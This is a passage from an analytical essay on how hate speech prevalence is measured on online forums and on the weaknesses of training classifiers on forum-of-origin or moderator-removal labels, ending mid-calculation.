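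Of the Gab posts, 43.3% were labelled hateful by a majority of the workers, nearly five times the share in the random sample. Most of the gap is more likely due to the keyword search than to the difference in definitions. On Reddit, the share was 23.5%, close to the figure for 4chan's /pol/. However, only the 4chan comments were sampled at random, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

In *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), six trained annotators found misogyny in 8.1% of entries from 34 subreddits. Earlier research had identified 12 of these subreddits as misogynistic, and the moderators of those 12 recommended the other 22. Some of the 22 were not misogynistic, such as r/AskFeminists and a support group for former members of r/TheRedPill, one of the original 12. The researchers avoided the skew of keyword sampling,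 but they took whole threads from each week's most popular posts, and these may differ from ordinary threads.

Another 71 subreddits, picked at random, supplied 16% of those entries. Even if none of that 16% were misogynistic, misogyny would make up only about 9.6% of the entries from the 34 chosen subreddits. The share that was hateful in any way may be higher, because racist abuse with no misogyny in it counted as non-misogynistic.

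The share of hateful text also depends on which sub-forums are sampled. De Gibert and colleagues sampled evenly from 22 sub-forums of Stormfront, so a quiet one counted as much as a busy one. Hateful sentences were more common in sub-forums on news, politics and particular countries, and less common in those on homeschooling, social gatherings and youth. Sampling in proportion to traffic could have given a different overall share. On the alt-right boards, 59% of comments in a cluster about Jews and Muslims were hateful, compared with 8% in a cluster about food and nutrition.

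A short sampling period can also coincide with unusual activity on a forum. *What is Gab?* (2018) found that activity on the site reacted strongly to events involving white nationalism. Qian and colleagues' Gab posts come from the month when a Gab user attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh, and the alt-right comments come from the weeks around the attack near San Diego. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) uses about 65,000 messages collected from the forum Incels.me just after an incel killed ten people with a van in Toronto. It reports misogyny in 30% of them, homophobia in 15% and racism in 3%. None of these studies shows how much the attacks changed the rate of hateful posts, but a sample from a single month is weak evidence about a forum's whole history.

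The counts so far are:

| Forum | Texts read | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8chan /pol/ | 1,991 random comments | Explicit or implicit hate | 34.4% |
| 4chan /pol/ | 1,992 random comments | Explicit or implicit hate | 24.0% |
| r/The_Donald | 1,998 random comments | Explicit or implicit hate | 13.8% |
| Stormfront | 9,916 sentences from 22 sub-forums | Attack on a group for its identity | 11.3%, or 13.0% with combinations |
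| Gab | 25,939 posts, mostly random | Degrading people or calling for violence | 9.2% |
| Gab | 33,776 posts from conversations with a hate term | Direct attack on a protected group | 43.3% |
| Ten subreddits | 22,324 comments from conversations with a hate term | Direct attack on a protected group | 23.5% |
| 16 subreddits | 23,417 entries from whole threads | Abuse of groups or individuals | 18.4% |
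| 34 chosen and 71 random subreddits | About 6,400 entries from popular threads | Misogyny | 8.1% |
| incels.is | 33,028 random posts, most labelled by GPT-4 | Violent speech, including implied | 15.7% |
| incels.is | 9,936 posts | Threat or use of force | 0.73% |
| Parler | 10,093 random posts | Threat or use of force | 1.56% |

No row reaches 50%. Under every one of these definitions, and even after a keyword search, most of the texts were not harmful.

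### Sentences, comments and threads

Stormfront looks less hateful than 4chan partly because researchers counted its sentences rather than whole comments. A long comment with one hateful sentence counts as one hateful comment, but it adds many harmless sentences to a count of sentences. The Stormfront data came from about 5,000 posts and contained 1,119 hateful sentences. If each was in a different post, about 22% of the posts would be hateful, or about 24% including the sentences that were hateful only in combination. Some posts probably had several hateful sentences, so the real figure is likely to be lower, but the choice of unit could explain much of the gap between 13% and 24%.

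Counting labels instead of texts has a smaller effect in the other direction. Guest and colleagues report that 10.6% of their labels were misogynistic, compared with 8.1% of entries, because one entry could get several misogynistic labels.

Annotators also find more hate when they can read the conversation. Whether a reply such as "Go do it!" is harmless depends on what the previous person proposed. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, annotators read each thread in order and reported needing the earlier comments for roughly 25% to 32% of the abuse. If they had seen each entry alone and missed all of these cases, the share of entries labelled abusive would have been about 13% instead of 18.4%.

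Annotators labelling sentences from Stormfront could see the whole post and ask for earlier ones. They asked for earlier posts for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8.0% of the others, often because they did not know the slang or could not tell whom an insult was aimed at. Counts made without context will therefore tend to be too low, and may be furthest off in forums with the most private vocabulary. A forum's reputation is also a kind of context, which gives some support to source labels. But because the reputation is the same for every comment, it cannot show which replies are hateful, as earlier comments can.

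### Counting by word list or classifier

Searching posts for listed words takes much less work than reading them. At least one term from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hateful terms, appeared in 12% of posts on 4chan's /pol/, half the share of hateful posts that coders later found by reading. On Gab, *What is Gab?* found hate words in 5.4% of 22 million posts, compared with 9.2% in the hand-coded sample.

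One reason for the shortfall is that much hatred is expressed without slurs. On r/The_Donald, 176 of the 275 hateful comments contained only implicit hate, such as a conspiracy theory about a group. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, 58% of the abuse of identity groups was what Vidgen and colleagues call animosity, or indirect abuse, such as ridiculing a group's experiences or accusing it of getting special treatment.

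Word lists also flag harmless texts. Every Reddit conversation that Qian and colleagues collected contained a listed term, but the crowd workers found no hate speech in 23.4% of them. On an ordinary platform, these false alarms can outnumber the hateful posts that a list misses. Hatebase terms appeared in 2.2% of a sample of tweets. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three annotators read each of 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022, and found that on average 0.7% were hateful. The comparison is rough because the years, languages and definitions differ, but /pol/ appears about five times as hateful as Twitter when measured by the word list and more than thirty times as hateful when measured by hand counts.

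Recent studies often use a classifier instead. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that 11.2% of posts on /pol/ contain hate speech. This is less than half the hand-coded share, although the board may have changed. When Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech detectors on their tweets, the best detector for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50%. With errors that large, a classifier's total is right only if it happens to miss as many hateful posts as it wrongly flags.

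Two automatic measures can even show opposite trends. *The Radicalization Pipeline* scored what 195 active members of the subreddit r/incels wrote across Reddit before and after they joined it. After they joined, their comments scored as more toxic on Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, but HateBERT classified a smaller share of them as hate speech. Both results could be correct, because toxicity and hate are different.

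### How much hate is there elsewhere?

These counts are a serious problem for anyone who uses a forum's name as a training or test label, but much less of a problem for anyone who chooses forums to find candidates for annotation, because that only requires hate to be more common there than elsewhere.

Hateful content is clearly more common on 4chan's /pol/ than on social media generally. Tonneau and colleagues found that less than 2% of tweets were hateful in every language and country they studied, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Vidgen and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% of English-language social media. If 0.7% of tweets were hateful, annotators would have to read about 143,000 to find 1,000 hateful ones, compared with about 4,200 comments at the rate on /pol/.

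The advantage shrinks when the definition is broad. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25% of the comments Reddit's moderators had left up in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020, violated norms shared across the site, which cover much more than hate. The 18.4% in the Contextual Abuse Dataset is only about three or four times as high.

Chen and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because the same team applied the same definition to every source. Besides posts from incels.is and Parler, they coded 9,973 posts from political subreddits and found that 12 (0.12%) were violent. Violence was about six times as common on incels.is and thirteen times as common on Parler, although both ratios are uncertain because they rely on only 12 violent subreddit posts. An annotator would need to read about 830 posts from the subreddits to find one violent post,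 compared with 136 from incels.is or 64 from Parler.

The kind of harm annotators find also depends on the forum. Of the 158 violent posts on Parler, 102 were political and one was sexual. Of the 73 on incels.is, two were political and 11 were sexual. A researcher who looked only on Parler, where violent posts are easiest to find, would have collected almost no sexual threats.

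## What do classifiers trained on hateful forums learn?

Most comments in hateful forums are harmless, so a classifier can become good at recognising such a forum without learning to recognise hate well. It may rely instead on the forum's subject or its members' slang. Saleem and colleagues ran several experiments that help distinguish these possibilities, but they never tested a classifier on comments labelled by annotators.

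One paper defines hateful speech in two ways. The first definition, which draws on sociological work about how communities form, is the talk of communities that identify themselves as hateful. The second is speech that expresses hatred of people because of their group identity. Comments such as "IP bans do literally nothing", which someone posted in a racist subreddit, are hateful under the first definition but not the second. The classifiers are trained on the first definition, but anyone who uses them to moderate a site presumably wants the second.

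### Three forums and their counterparts

For each of three groups that Reddit users often target, the researchers took the most active hateful subreddit and the most active support community.

| Target | Hateful subreddit | Comments | Support community | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | A racist subreddit with a slur in its name | 350,851 | r/racism | 9,778 |
| Fat people | FatPeopleHate | 1,577,681 | r/loseit, on losing weight | 658,515 |
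| Women | r/TheRedPill | 51,504 | r/TwoXChromosomes | 66,390 |

The argument from self-declared hatred applies less clearly to TheRedPill than to the first two hateful subreddits, whose names express their members' contempt. TheRedPill's name does not, and the paper cites no statement in which its members say they hate women.

Saleem and colleagues trained their main classifiers to separate each hateful subreddit's comments from random Reddit comments. They deleted punctuation, numbers and very common words, then represented each comment only by the remaining words, with more weight on rare ones. Three standard algorithms (naive Bayes, support vector machines and logistic regression) learned which words point to the hateful subreddit. Logistic regression, for example, learns a number for each word and adds up the numbers for the words in a comment. Because it ignores word order, "calorie"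 adds the same amount to the score whether the writer is mocking a stranger or describing a diet.

The researchers trained and tested each classifier ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the comments and testing on the rest. Half the comments came from the hateful subreddit and half from elsewhere. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.81 for every algorithm and subreddit. Logistic regression had a precision of 0.82 to 0.87 and a recall of 0.73 to 0.75.

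The keyword classifiers used for comparison were logistic regressions trained to separate random Reddit comments containing at least one of 30 keywords from comments containing none. The best of three keyword lists for each target gave an accuracy of 0.63 for the racist subreddit, 0.57 for FatPeopleHate and 0.70 for TheRedPill. These were weak baselines, because an algorithm had picked the keywords from the hateful subreddits' own vocabulary, and the top words for FatPeopleHate by one method included "time", "work" and "week". The comparison also favoured the community-trained classifiers, because it tested how well a classifier recognised the hateful subreddit, and only they had been trained on that subreddit's comments.

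The community-trained classifiers also worked on other sites. Saleem and colleagues tested them on three Voat communities with the same names as the subreddits and on two independent web forums, one racist and one hostile to women. Accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.82. The test used a *source-disjoint split*, in which no forum supplies both training and test comments, so the classifiers could not score well just from one subreddit's nicknames and running jokes. However, Voat's users were similar to Reddit's, and all the new forums covered the same subjects as the subreddits.

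The paper says that community-trained classifiers beat the keyword classifiers in every case, but in its results for the web forum hostile to women, two of the keyword classifiers were more accurate (0.78 and 0.79) than the classifier trained on TheRedPill (0.77).

### What a recall of 0.73 implies

All of these scores measure agreement with source labels. The evaluation is therefore circular, because the test set depends on the same assumption as the training set.

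In the invented forum, a perfect hate detector's recall equalled the share of the forum's comments that were hateful. If 24% of the comments in the racist subreddit were hateful, as on 4chan's politics board, a perfect detector would have a recall of 0.24. Logistic regression had a recall of 0.73, so out of every 100 comments in the subreddit it would have flagged at least 49 harmless ones, or 64% of the harmless comments. Yet its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 11% of random Reddit comments. Something other than hatred would have to explain the difference, and the forum's subject is the obvious candidate.

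Alternatively, the subreddit may have been much more hateful than 4chan. Suppose that the classifier caught every hateful comment and flagged 11% of harmless comments wherever they appeared. If *h* is the hateful share of the subreddit, then

*h* + 0.11 (1 − *h*) = 0.73

and *h* is about 70%. The same calculation gives 68% for FatPeopleHate and 71% for TheRedPill. If the classifiers missed some of the hate, the shares would have to be higher still. Naive Bayes had a recall of 0.90 on TheRedPill, which would require at least 84% of its comments to be hateful.

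None of the hand counts in the last section came near these figures, and Guest and colleagues found misogyny in fewer than one in ten entries from a group of 34 subreddits that included TheRedPill. A forum devoted to contempt for one group could be more hateful than a politics board, so 70% is not impossible for the racist subreddit or FatPeopleHate, but readers cannot tell from the published scores whether the share is that high. In the test on the racist subreddit, about 83% of the flagged comments would be hateful if 70% of the subreddit's comments were hateful, but at most about 29% would be if the share was 24%. The precision against source labels would be 0.87 in both cases.

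### Separating the topic from the hatred

Saleem and colleagues also measured how much vocabulary each hateful subreddit shares with its support community. They used a topic model to list the words that most distinguish each subreddit from Reddit in general. For each pair, they then calculated the *Jaccard index*, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 0.28 for the racist subreddit and r/racism, 0.50 for TheRedPill and TwoXChromosomes, and 0.76 for FatPeopleHate and loseit. Of the 15 top words for FatPeopleHate, 13 were also top words for loseit, including "calorie", "diet" and "goal".

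This overlap, which the paper presents as a weakness of keyword searches, is also a problem for the community-trained classifiers. If words about dieting distinguish FatPeopleHate from random comments, a classifier trained on that contrast will probably also flag loseit users discussing their own diets. The paper does not report how often this happened.

The researchers trained new classifiers to separate each hateful subreddit from its support community. Accuracy was 0.79 to 0.80 for the racist subreddit, similar for TheRedPill, and 0.83 to 0.85 for FatPeopleHate. This is good evidence that the paired forums differ in more than topic, especially because the pair with the most similar vocabulary was the easiest to separate. But the difference may not be hatred. People in a weight-loss forum are likely to write about their own progress and encourage each other, so a classifier could assign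 a harmless remark about somebody else's lunch to FatPeopleHate. The result also doesn't show that the main classifiers learned this difference, since they could separate a hateful subreddit's comments from random ones without it.

The last test measured whether a classifier trained on one hateful subreddit could identify text from another. The table gives Cohen's kappa for logistic regression on each kind of test.

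| Trained on | Same subreddit | Same target, Voat | Same target, web forum | Other two hateful subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist subreddit | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.15 (FatPeopleHate), 0.08 (TheRedPill) |
| FatPeopleHate | 0.57 | 0.62 | Not tested | 0.08 (racist subreddit), 0.15 (TheRedPill) |
| TheRedPill | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.03 (racist subreddit), 0.19 (FatPeopleHate) |

The classifiers recognised forums about the same group on other sites but hardly recognised forums about a different group on the same site. For example, the classifier trained on TheRedPill flagged 28% of comments from the racist subreddit, compared with about 25% of random comments.

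The classifiers had not learned a general idea of contempt for a group. Their precision in these tests was between 0.53 and 0.72, whereas a perfect hate detector's would be close to 1. Low recall alone would not show this, because even a perfect detector would leave a forum's harmless comments unflagged.

These classifiers may still have learned something about contempt for one group. Insults differ from target to target, so a model that recognises racism very well might fail to recognise abuse of fat people. Saleem and colleagues conclude that a hate speech classifier needs training data about the group it is meant to protect. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* that models trained on annotated hate speech, rather than source labels, also tend to do badly on datasets they were not trained on.

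### The case for accepting the noise

Saleem and colleagues anticipate the objection that they equate the language of a hateful community with hateful language. They reply that annotators also make mistakes and that hand-coded data would be far smaller. This is a reasonable defence of using source labels for training, but it is less convincing for testing, because a test set needs far fewer comments and annotators' mistakes differ from those in source labels. Even inconsistent annotators would be unlikely to mark a comment as hateful just because it mentioned calories.

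They also argue that precision is the fairest measure, since the hateful speech in the test set should come only from the hateful forum. But precision against source labels can be high even when most of the flagged comments are not harmful. In the invented example, only about 24% of the comments flagged by the crude program, which flagged every mention of body weight, were harmful. Measured against source labels, the program would still have a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.80. Both figures are higher than those of logistic regression in the tests against random comments.

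Saleem and colleagues read some of the classifier's errors for the racist subreddit. Most of the forum comments it had missed were harmless, such as complaints about other websites, so counting them as errors made the classifier look worse than it was. A few of the random comments counted as wrongly flagged were racist, though more were harmless. Saleem and colleagues conclude that the classifier's true performance is probably higher than its scores.

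That doesn't follow, because they looked for mistakes mainly among the comments counted as errors. A harmless comment from the forum that the classifier flagged counts as a success, so it would never appear in a sample of errors. They did look at some successes that the keyword classifiers had missed, and found many that were clearly hateful without using a slur, including one that compared black people to animals. This shows that the classifier can find hate that word lists miss, but not how many of the forum comments it flags are hateful. Reading a few hundred of those comments, chosen at random, would have given an estimate.

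The paper also reports that preliminary results were similar when only one test comment in 11, 101 or 1,001 came from the hateful forum. Recall may have stayed similar, but precision can hardly have done so. If the classifier still flagged 73% of forum comments and 11% of others, its precision would be 40%, 6% and 0.7% respectively. Hate can be nearly this rare in practice. Annotators for *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017) found 31 hateful tweets in a random sample of 5,000 from around the 2016 US election. At that rate, even a classifier that caught 73% of hateful tweets and flagged 11% of the rest would be right about only 4% of the tweets it flagged.

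### Comparing a post with nine communities

A classifier can use a post's similarity to a forum as a feature without taking the post's label from the forum. In *The Bag of Communities*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues predicted whether a post was abusive from its similarity to nine communities. According to Georgia Tech, five of these, including 4chan, were full of abuse, and four, including the heavily moderated MetaFilter, were supportive. Posts were more likely to be abusive if they resembled 4chan and less likely if they resembled MetaFilter.

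The researchers tried this on a tenth site, a large unnamed community. A static version, which used no training posts from that site, was about 75% accurate. A dynamic version, which also learned from batches of the site's moderation decisions as they arrived, reached 91.18% accuracy after 100,000 posts. Georgia Tech reports that both did better than a model trained only on the site's own data.

The test labels appear to have been moderators' decisions, since the training batches consisted of "human-moderated posts" and Chandrasekharan describes the dynamic model as learning which comments get moderated. If so, the evaluation avoids the circularity of the one by Saleem and colleagues, because a post's source forum would not determine its label. But it measures agreement with moderators, who may have removed posts for reasons other than abuse. A later study by Chandrasekharan and Gilbert,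 *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, found that moderators widely removed criticism of moderators, among other things.

Posts that moderators left up are not reliably harmless either. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* estimates that Reddit's moderators removed only one in twenty comments that broke site-wide norms in 2016. Some posts that the static version appeared to misclassify could therefore have been abuse that moderators missed. Some of the later gain could also have come from learning one site's rules and level of tolerance.

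Using nine similarities as features still has an advantage over using one forum as a label. If resemblance to 4chan is a poor guide on a new site, the dynamic version can learn from the moderators' decisions to give it less weight, which a classifier trained only on source labels can't do.

### Tests against human judgment

Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues (2020) later compared source-trained classifiers with people's judgments in *Countering hate on social media*. They used tweets from members of two opposed German groups. Reconquista Germanica was an organised far-right group that set out to disrupt political discussion, and Reconquista Internet formed to answer it with counter speech. The researchers labelled about 4.7 million tweets from Reconquista Germanica members as hate and 4.3 million from Reconquista Internet members as counter speech, whatever each tweet contained.

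The classifier's F1 against these labels was 0.76 when it classified every tweet, and 0.94 when it left the least certain two thirds unclassified. People then rated 5,000 tweets on a scale from "very likely counter speech" to "very likely hate speech". Their ratings had a 0.94 correlation with the classifier's scores, which looks like very strong support for source labels.

The correlation between the tweets' scores and their ratings probably overstates how closely the two agree. The researchers sampled tweets evenly across the whole range of scores, so extreme tweets, which are easier to judge, were probably more common in the sample than in ordinary conversation. Their chart also averages the ratings of tweets with nearly identical scores. If they calculated the correlation from those averages, it leaves out much of the disagreement about individual tweets.

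In a follow-up paper, *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, Garland, Young and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the classifier recognises speech typical of each group, as a proxy for hate and counter speech. The words most typical of tweets it labelled hateful were about Chancellor Angela Merkel and migrants, while those most typical of counter speech were about Nazis and far-right rallies. Before Reconquista Internet formed, it classified roughly 30% of replies to prominent German accounts as hateful, far above the rates of under 2% that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. A higher rate is expected because the researchers chose accounts that the far-right group often targeted, but a classifier that associates migrants with hate will also count some ordinary criticism of immigration policy as hateful.

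Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*. They collected 4.3 million posts from sources such as Stormfront, white supremacist threads on 4chan and the leaked chats of a white supremacist group. They dropped posts of ten words or fewer, sorted the rest into 30 topics, and had one researcher read 20 posts from each. They kept only posts from the six most ideological topics in the training data. For the negative class, they used neutral texts matched by topic and platform, such as comments from r/politics, and added anti-racist texts.

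Yoder and colleagues warn that a model tested on more source-labelled text could score well by telling 4chan from Reddit, so they tested on texts that people had labelled for white supremacism. One test set consists of comments from the alt-right boards in the last section, excluding comments that coders had marked only as hate speech. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for models trained on three kinds of data. The annotated training data never came from the dataset being tested.

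| Test texts | Annotated texts | Source labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 55% white supremacist | 0.552 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| 4chan, 8chan and r/The_Donald, 7% | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Tweets, 2% | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.889 |
| Offline propaganda, 92% | 0.685 | 0.851 | 0.892 |

Training on source labels worked better than training on annotated texts on all four sets, and combining the two worked best on all but the first set of tweets, on which the original annotators had barely agreed (kappa 0.11). The advantage of source labels was small when the annotated training data included texts from the same datasets as the test, with a mean AUC of 0.832 against 0.814. The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers kept six topics partly because that number gave the best results on the evaluation sets. Even so, these results are much better evidence than agreement with a forum's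 name, and they suggest that a model can learn more from source labels than which forum a post came from, if researchers filter the forum posts and choose the background carefully.

The model still often misclassified harmless mentions of marginalised groups as white supremacist. Yoder and colleagues tested it on 762 artificial sentences that mention these groups without hatred, some of them positive, others quoting hate speech to reject it or using reclaimed slurs. The model classified 60.5% of these sentences correctly when its negative class contained only neutral texts. Replacing some of the neutral texts with anti-racist ones raised this to 69.2% but lowered mean AUC on the four annotated sets from 0.843 to 0.828.

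Another option is to train a model on a forum's vocabulary without labelling any of its posts as hateful. HateBERT was trained this way on posts from banned subreddits, then trained to detect abuse using annotated examples. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that, on all three annotated datasets tested, HateBERT beat the same model without the training on subreddit posts. Harmless posts do less damage with this method because the abuse labels come from annotators.

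Saleem's later work, *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities* (2021), also relied on annotators. They labelled comments containing slurs from hateful subreddits and support communities, and found almost equal numbers of derogatory and non-derogatory comments. Information about the community a comment came from helped both language models and people avoid mistaking harmless uses of slurs for abuse.

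## What does a moderator's removal say about a comment?

Unlike source labels, removal labels can differ between comments in the same forum. But moderators also remove harmless comments and overlook harmful ones, and researchers have tried to measure how often each happens.

### How researchers recover removed comments

When a moderator removes a Reddit comment, its text disappears from the site, so researchers must save it beforehand. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) copied comments from across Reddit as users posted them between May 2016 and March 2017. They checked each comment again a day later and, if Reddit showed "[removed]" in place of the text, took the original from their copy. This gave them 4.6 million removed comments.

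The researchers then discarded about 100,000 automatic notices from AutoModerator, along with all replies to removed comments. After dropping subreddits that were not in English or had fewer than 5,000 removals, they had 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 subreddits. They counted any comment still visible after 24 hours as kept.

Reddit marks a removed comment the same way whether a person or AutoModerator removed it, so the dataset does not show which one did. The dataset also does not distinguish comments that no moderator saw from those that a moderator read and approved. These limits affect much of the later research, because other teams have reused the same removals to study norms, estimate how common abuse is and train language models.

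Newspapers sometimes give researchers their own moderation records. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) uses comments, including rejected ones, from a large German newspaper whose staff check every comment before publishing it. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) uses a million posts from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, marked as online or offline. Professional moderators also labelled 11,773 posts from the same collection for features such as discrimination, inappropriate language and being off-topic. When staff check every comment first, somebody has approved each published comment, which is often not true on Reddit. However, a rejected comment is not necessarily harmful, since the German newspaper checks comments partly to avoid legal trouble.

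### Rules for all of Reddit and rules for one subreddit

To find out what moderators were enforcing, Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the 100 subreddits on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. The average F1 was 71.4%. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million removed comments to predict, for each comment, which of the subreddits would have removed it.

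The researchers identified site-wide norms, which the paper calls *macro* norms, from comments that at least 96 classifiers would remove. They also grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, and looked for comments that one group would remove and the others would keep. These comments revealed *meso* norms, shared within a group, and *micro* norms, specific to a single subreddit. For each group, a topic model sorted the comments into ten topics. Three annotators read ten comments from each topic and described the norm those comments broke.

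| Scale | Norms | Examples of what breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Macro: nearly all 100 subreddits | 8 | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, links to pornography, criticism of moderators |
| Meso: a group of subreddits | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks, Wikipedia links used as evidence, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants |
| Micro: one subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories in r/askscience, references to films in r/AskReddit |

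Even the macro norms are only partly about harm. Some prohibit attacks on Reddit itself or political views about Donald Trump, and which views are unwelcome depends on the subreddit. Only three subreddits (r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool) have a norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants. The macro norm against racist hate speech should cover some of the same comments, but the classifiers may have recognised slurs more easily than hostility expressed in ordinary words. Labelling comments by removal could therefore mark the same hostile comment about immigrants as harmful in r/gifs and harmless in r/news, although it would be equally hurtful in both.

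These norms come from the predictions of classifiers that make many mistakes (their F1 is 71%). One of the meso norms, for a group of 43 subreddits, is against "excessive hedging". Its example is a mild remark that someone else may not have meant what the reader thought. Moderators may have removed such comments, or the classifiers may have picked up a phrase that is common in arguments. The annotators also couldn't tell which norm was broken in 32 of the 100 topics they coded. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the classifiers added noise, or that the annotators lacked the surrounding conversation and knowledge of the subreddit. If people who read the comments often can't tell why moderators would remove them, a removal is weak evidence that the text is harmful.

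### Which words predict a removal

Norms such as "no personal attacks" don't specify what a particular subreddit counts as an attack. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, used the same removals to look for more exact criteria. They trained a separate model for each subreddit to predict removal by splitting every comment into two pieces, scoring each piece alone and combining the scores. The trained model can therefore score a short phrase by itself, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it predicts removal.

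| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "Tesla" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "holy shit" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The high score for "Russian" in r/politics reflects abuse, because users there accused each other of being Russian spies. The scores in r/Games mostly reflect its strictness about staying on topic. Mentioning Trump is a stronger sign of removal there than swearing, and place names such as "Utah" also score unusually high. In r/fantasyfootball, some of the phrases that best predict removal are "thinking about starting" and "should I use", probably because the subreddit forbids separate threads about a user's own team.

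Kim and colleagues also tested how the models handle comments that mention moderators. They had chatbots write 50 comments that contained the word "mod" but no criticism, and 16 of 60 subreddit classifiers flagged all 50. This had some basis in the data, since moderators in 16% of subreddits had removed more than 90% of the comments there that mentioned "mod".

That figure probably overstates how often moderators remove such comments from the site, because the dataset contains equal numbers of removed and kept comments. If a harmless word appears nine times as often in removed comments as in kept ones, 90% of the comments containing it in a balanced dataset will be removed ones. If moderators remove 5% of all comments, the typical rate that Kim and colleagues give, they would remove about 32% of comments containing the word, which is still more than six times the overall rate.

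Personal attacks are closer to what most people mean by harm, but tolerance for them also varies. Direct insults to someone's intelligence had an average score of 0.84, and phrases typical of intrusive advice averaged 0.57. At least one of the six subreddits the researchers compared was much more tolerant of the intrusive-advice phrases, possibly because its users come for advice. Moderators there may be right to allow them, but a dataset that pools removals from many subreddits would then give conflicting labels to similar comments.

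### Removed comments that are not offensive

In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits in English, German, French and Spanish, and checked after a week which ones were gone. Moderators had removed less than 2% of the English comments and even fewer in the other languages. The researchers then hand-coded 1,238 comments, about two thirds of which had been removed.

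Removed comments were only somewhat more likely to be offensive than kept ones (about 28% versus 20%). Many of the inoffensive removed comments criticised the subreddit or disagreed with its purpose. For example, moderators of r/halo, a subreddit about a video game series, removed a comment that began "i was disappointed when i got the halo console".

These shares give a rough estimate of the two rates introduced earlier, *a* and *b*, with offensiveness as the harm. If the same shares held for the English comments, of which moderators removed about 1.85%, an offensive comment would have a 2.6% chance of removal and an inoffensive one a 1.7% chance. Under the AUC formula given earlier, even a perfect detector of offensive comments would score only 0.54 against removals, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

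The true gap in English may be larger, since the hand-coded sample was small and mixed four languages. One of the existing offensiveness classifiers that Ye and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.61 on the English removals, though it may also have detected something besides offensiveness that moderators dislike. A classifier trained on removals did slightly better, at 0.67.

To examine the errors, the researchers scored 1,000 removed and 1,000 kept English comments with both kinds of classifier, one trained to detect offensive language and one trained on removals. The two classifiers agreed that 47.7% of the removed comments were acceptable (23.85% of the whole sample) and that 4.3% of the kept comments should have been removed (2.15% of the whole sample).

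The balanced sample makes the second figure look small. Among 100,000 ordinary English comments, moderators would remove about 1,850, including roughly 880 that neither classifier flagged. They would also keep about 4,200 that both classifiers flagged, more than twice the number they would remove. Both classifiers can wrongly flag the same comment, but Ye and colleagues report that most of the comments in this group were highly offensive. They attribute these cases to moderators' errors or biases.

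Ye and colleagues asked annotators to identify the rule broken by each of 145 comments removed from a subreddit about stocks. Of the 111 clearest cases, 54 lacked context, 36 were uncivil and 21 were spam or self-promotion.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11.8 million messages from 2021 to 2025 in which Reddit moderators or their bots explained a removal. Among the messages sorted by reason, 55% concerned the user's account, for example because it was new or had too few points from other users' votes. Another 19% concerned formatting, and only 1.2% concerned harmful or illegal content. That last share was 0.6% for bots, 4.1% for moderators writing from personal accounts and 7.2% for accounts shared by a moderation team.

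Harm may be more common among unexplained removals, because moderators may not bother to explain a removal to someone who posted abuse. Some uncivil comments probably also fell under "rule or scope violations", which made up 11% of the cases. But removals for account problems seriously complicate training a classifier on text, because the same sentence would be labelled harmful if a newcomer wrote it and harmless if a regular did.

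### Harmful comments that stay up

Finding harmful comments that moderators missed is harder, because they are scattered among millions of ordinary ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* combines classifiers with annotators to estimate how many comments on Reddit break the eight macro norms. It covers 97 of the 100 subreddits that Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied, because Reddit no longer hosted the other three.

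The researchers trained one classifier per subreddit on removed and kept comments. They then ran all 97 classifiers on 5,000 kept comments from each subreddit and flagged a comment if at least 80 classifiers predicted its removal. This test was deliberately loose, and only about one in five flagged comments broke a norm. Crowd workers who had passed a training exercise judged the flagged comments, with three reading each one. One of the researchers read a sample of the unflagged comments and judged that about 1% broke a norm.

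The subreddit r/videos shows how these numbers fit together. In one run of the calculation, the classifiers flagged 25% of its kept comments, and about 20% of flagged comments broke a norm. The estimated share of violations was therefore

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575

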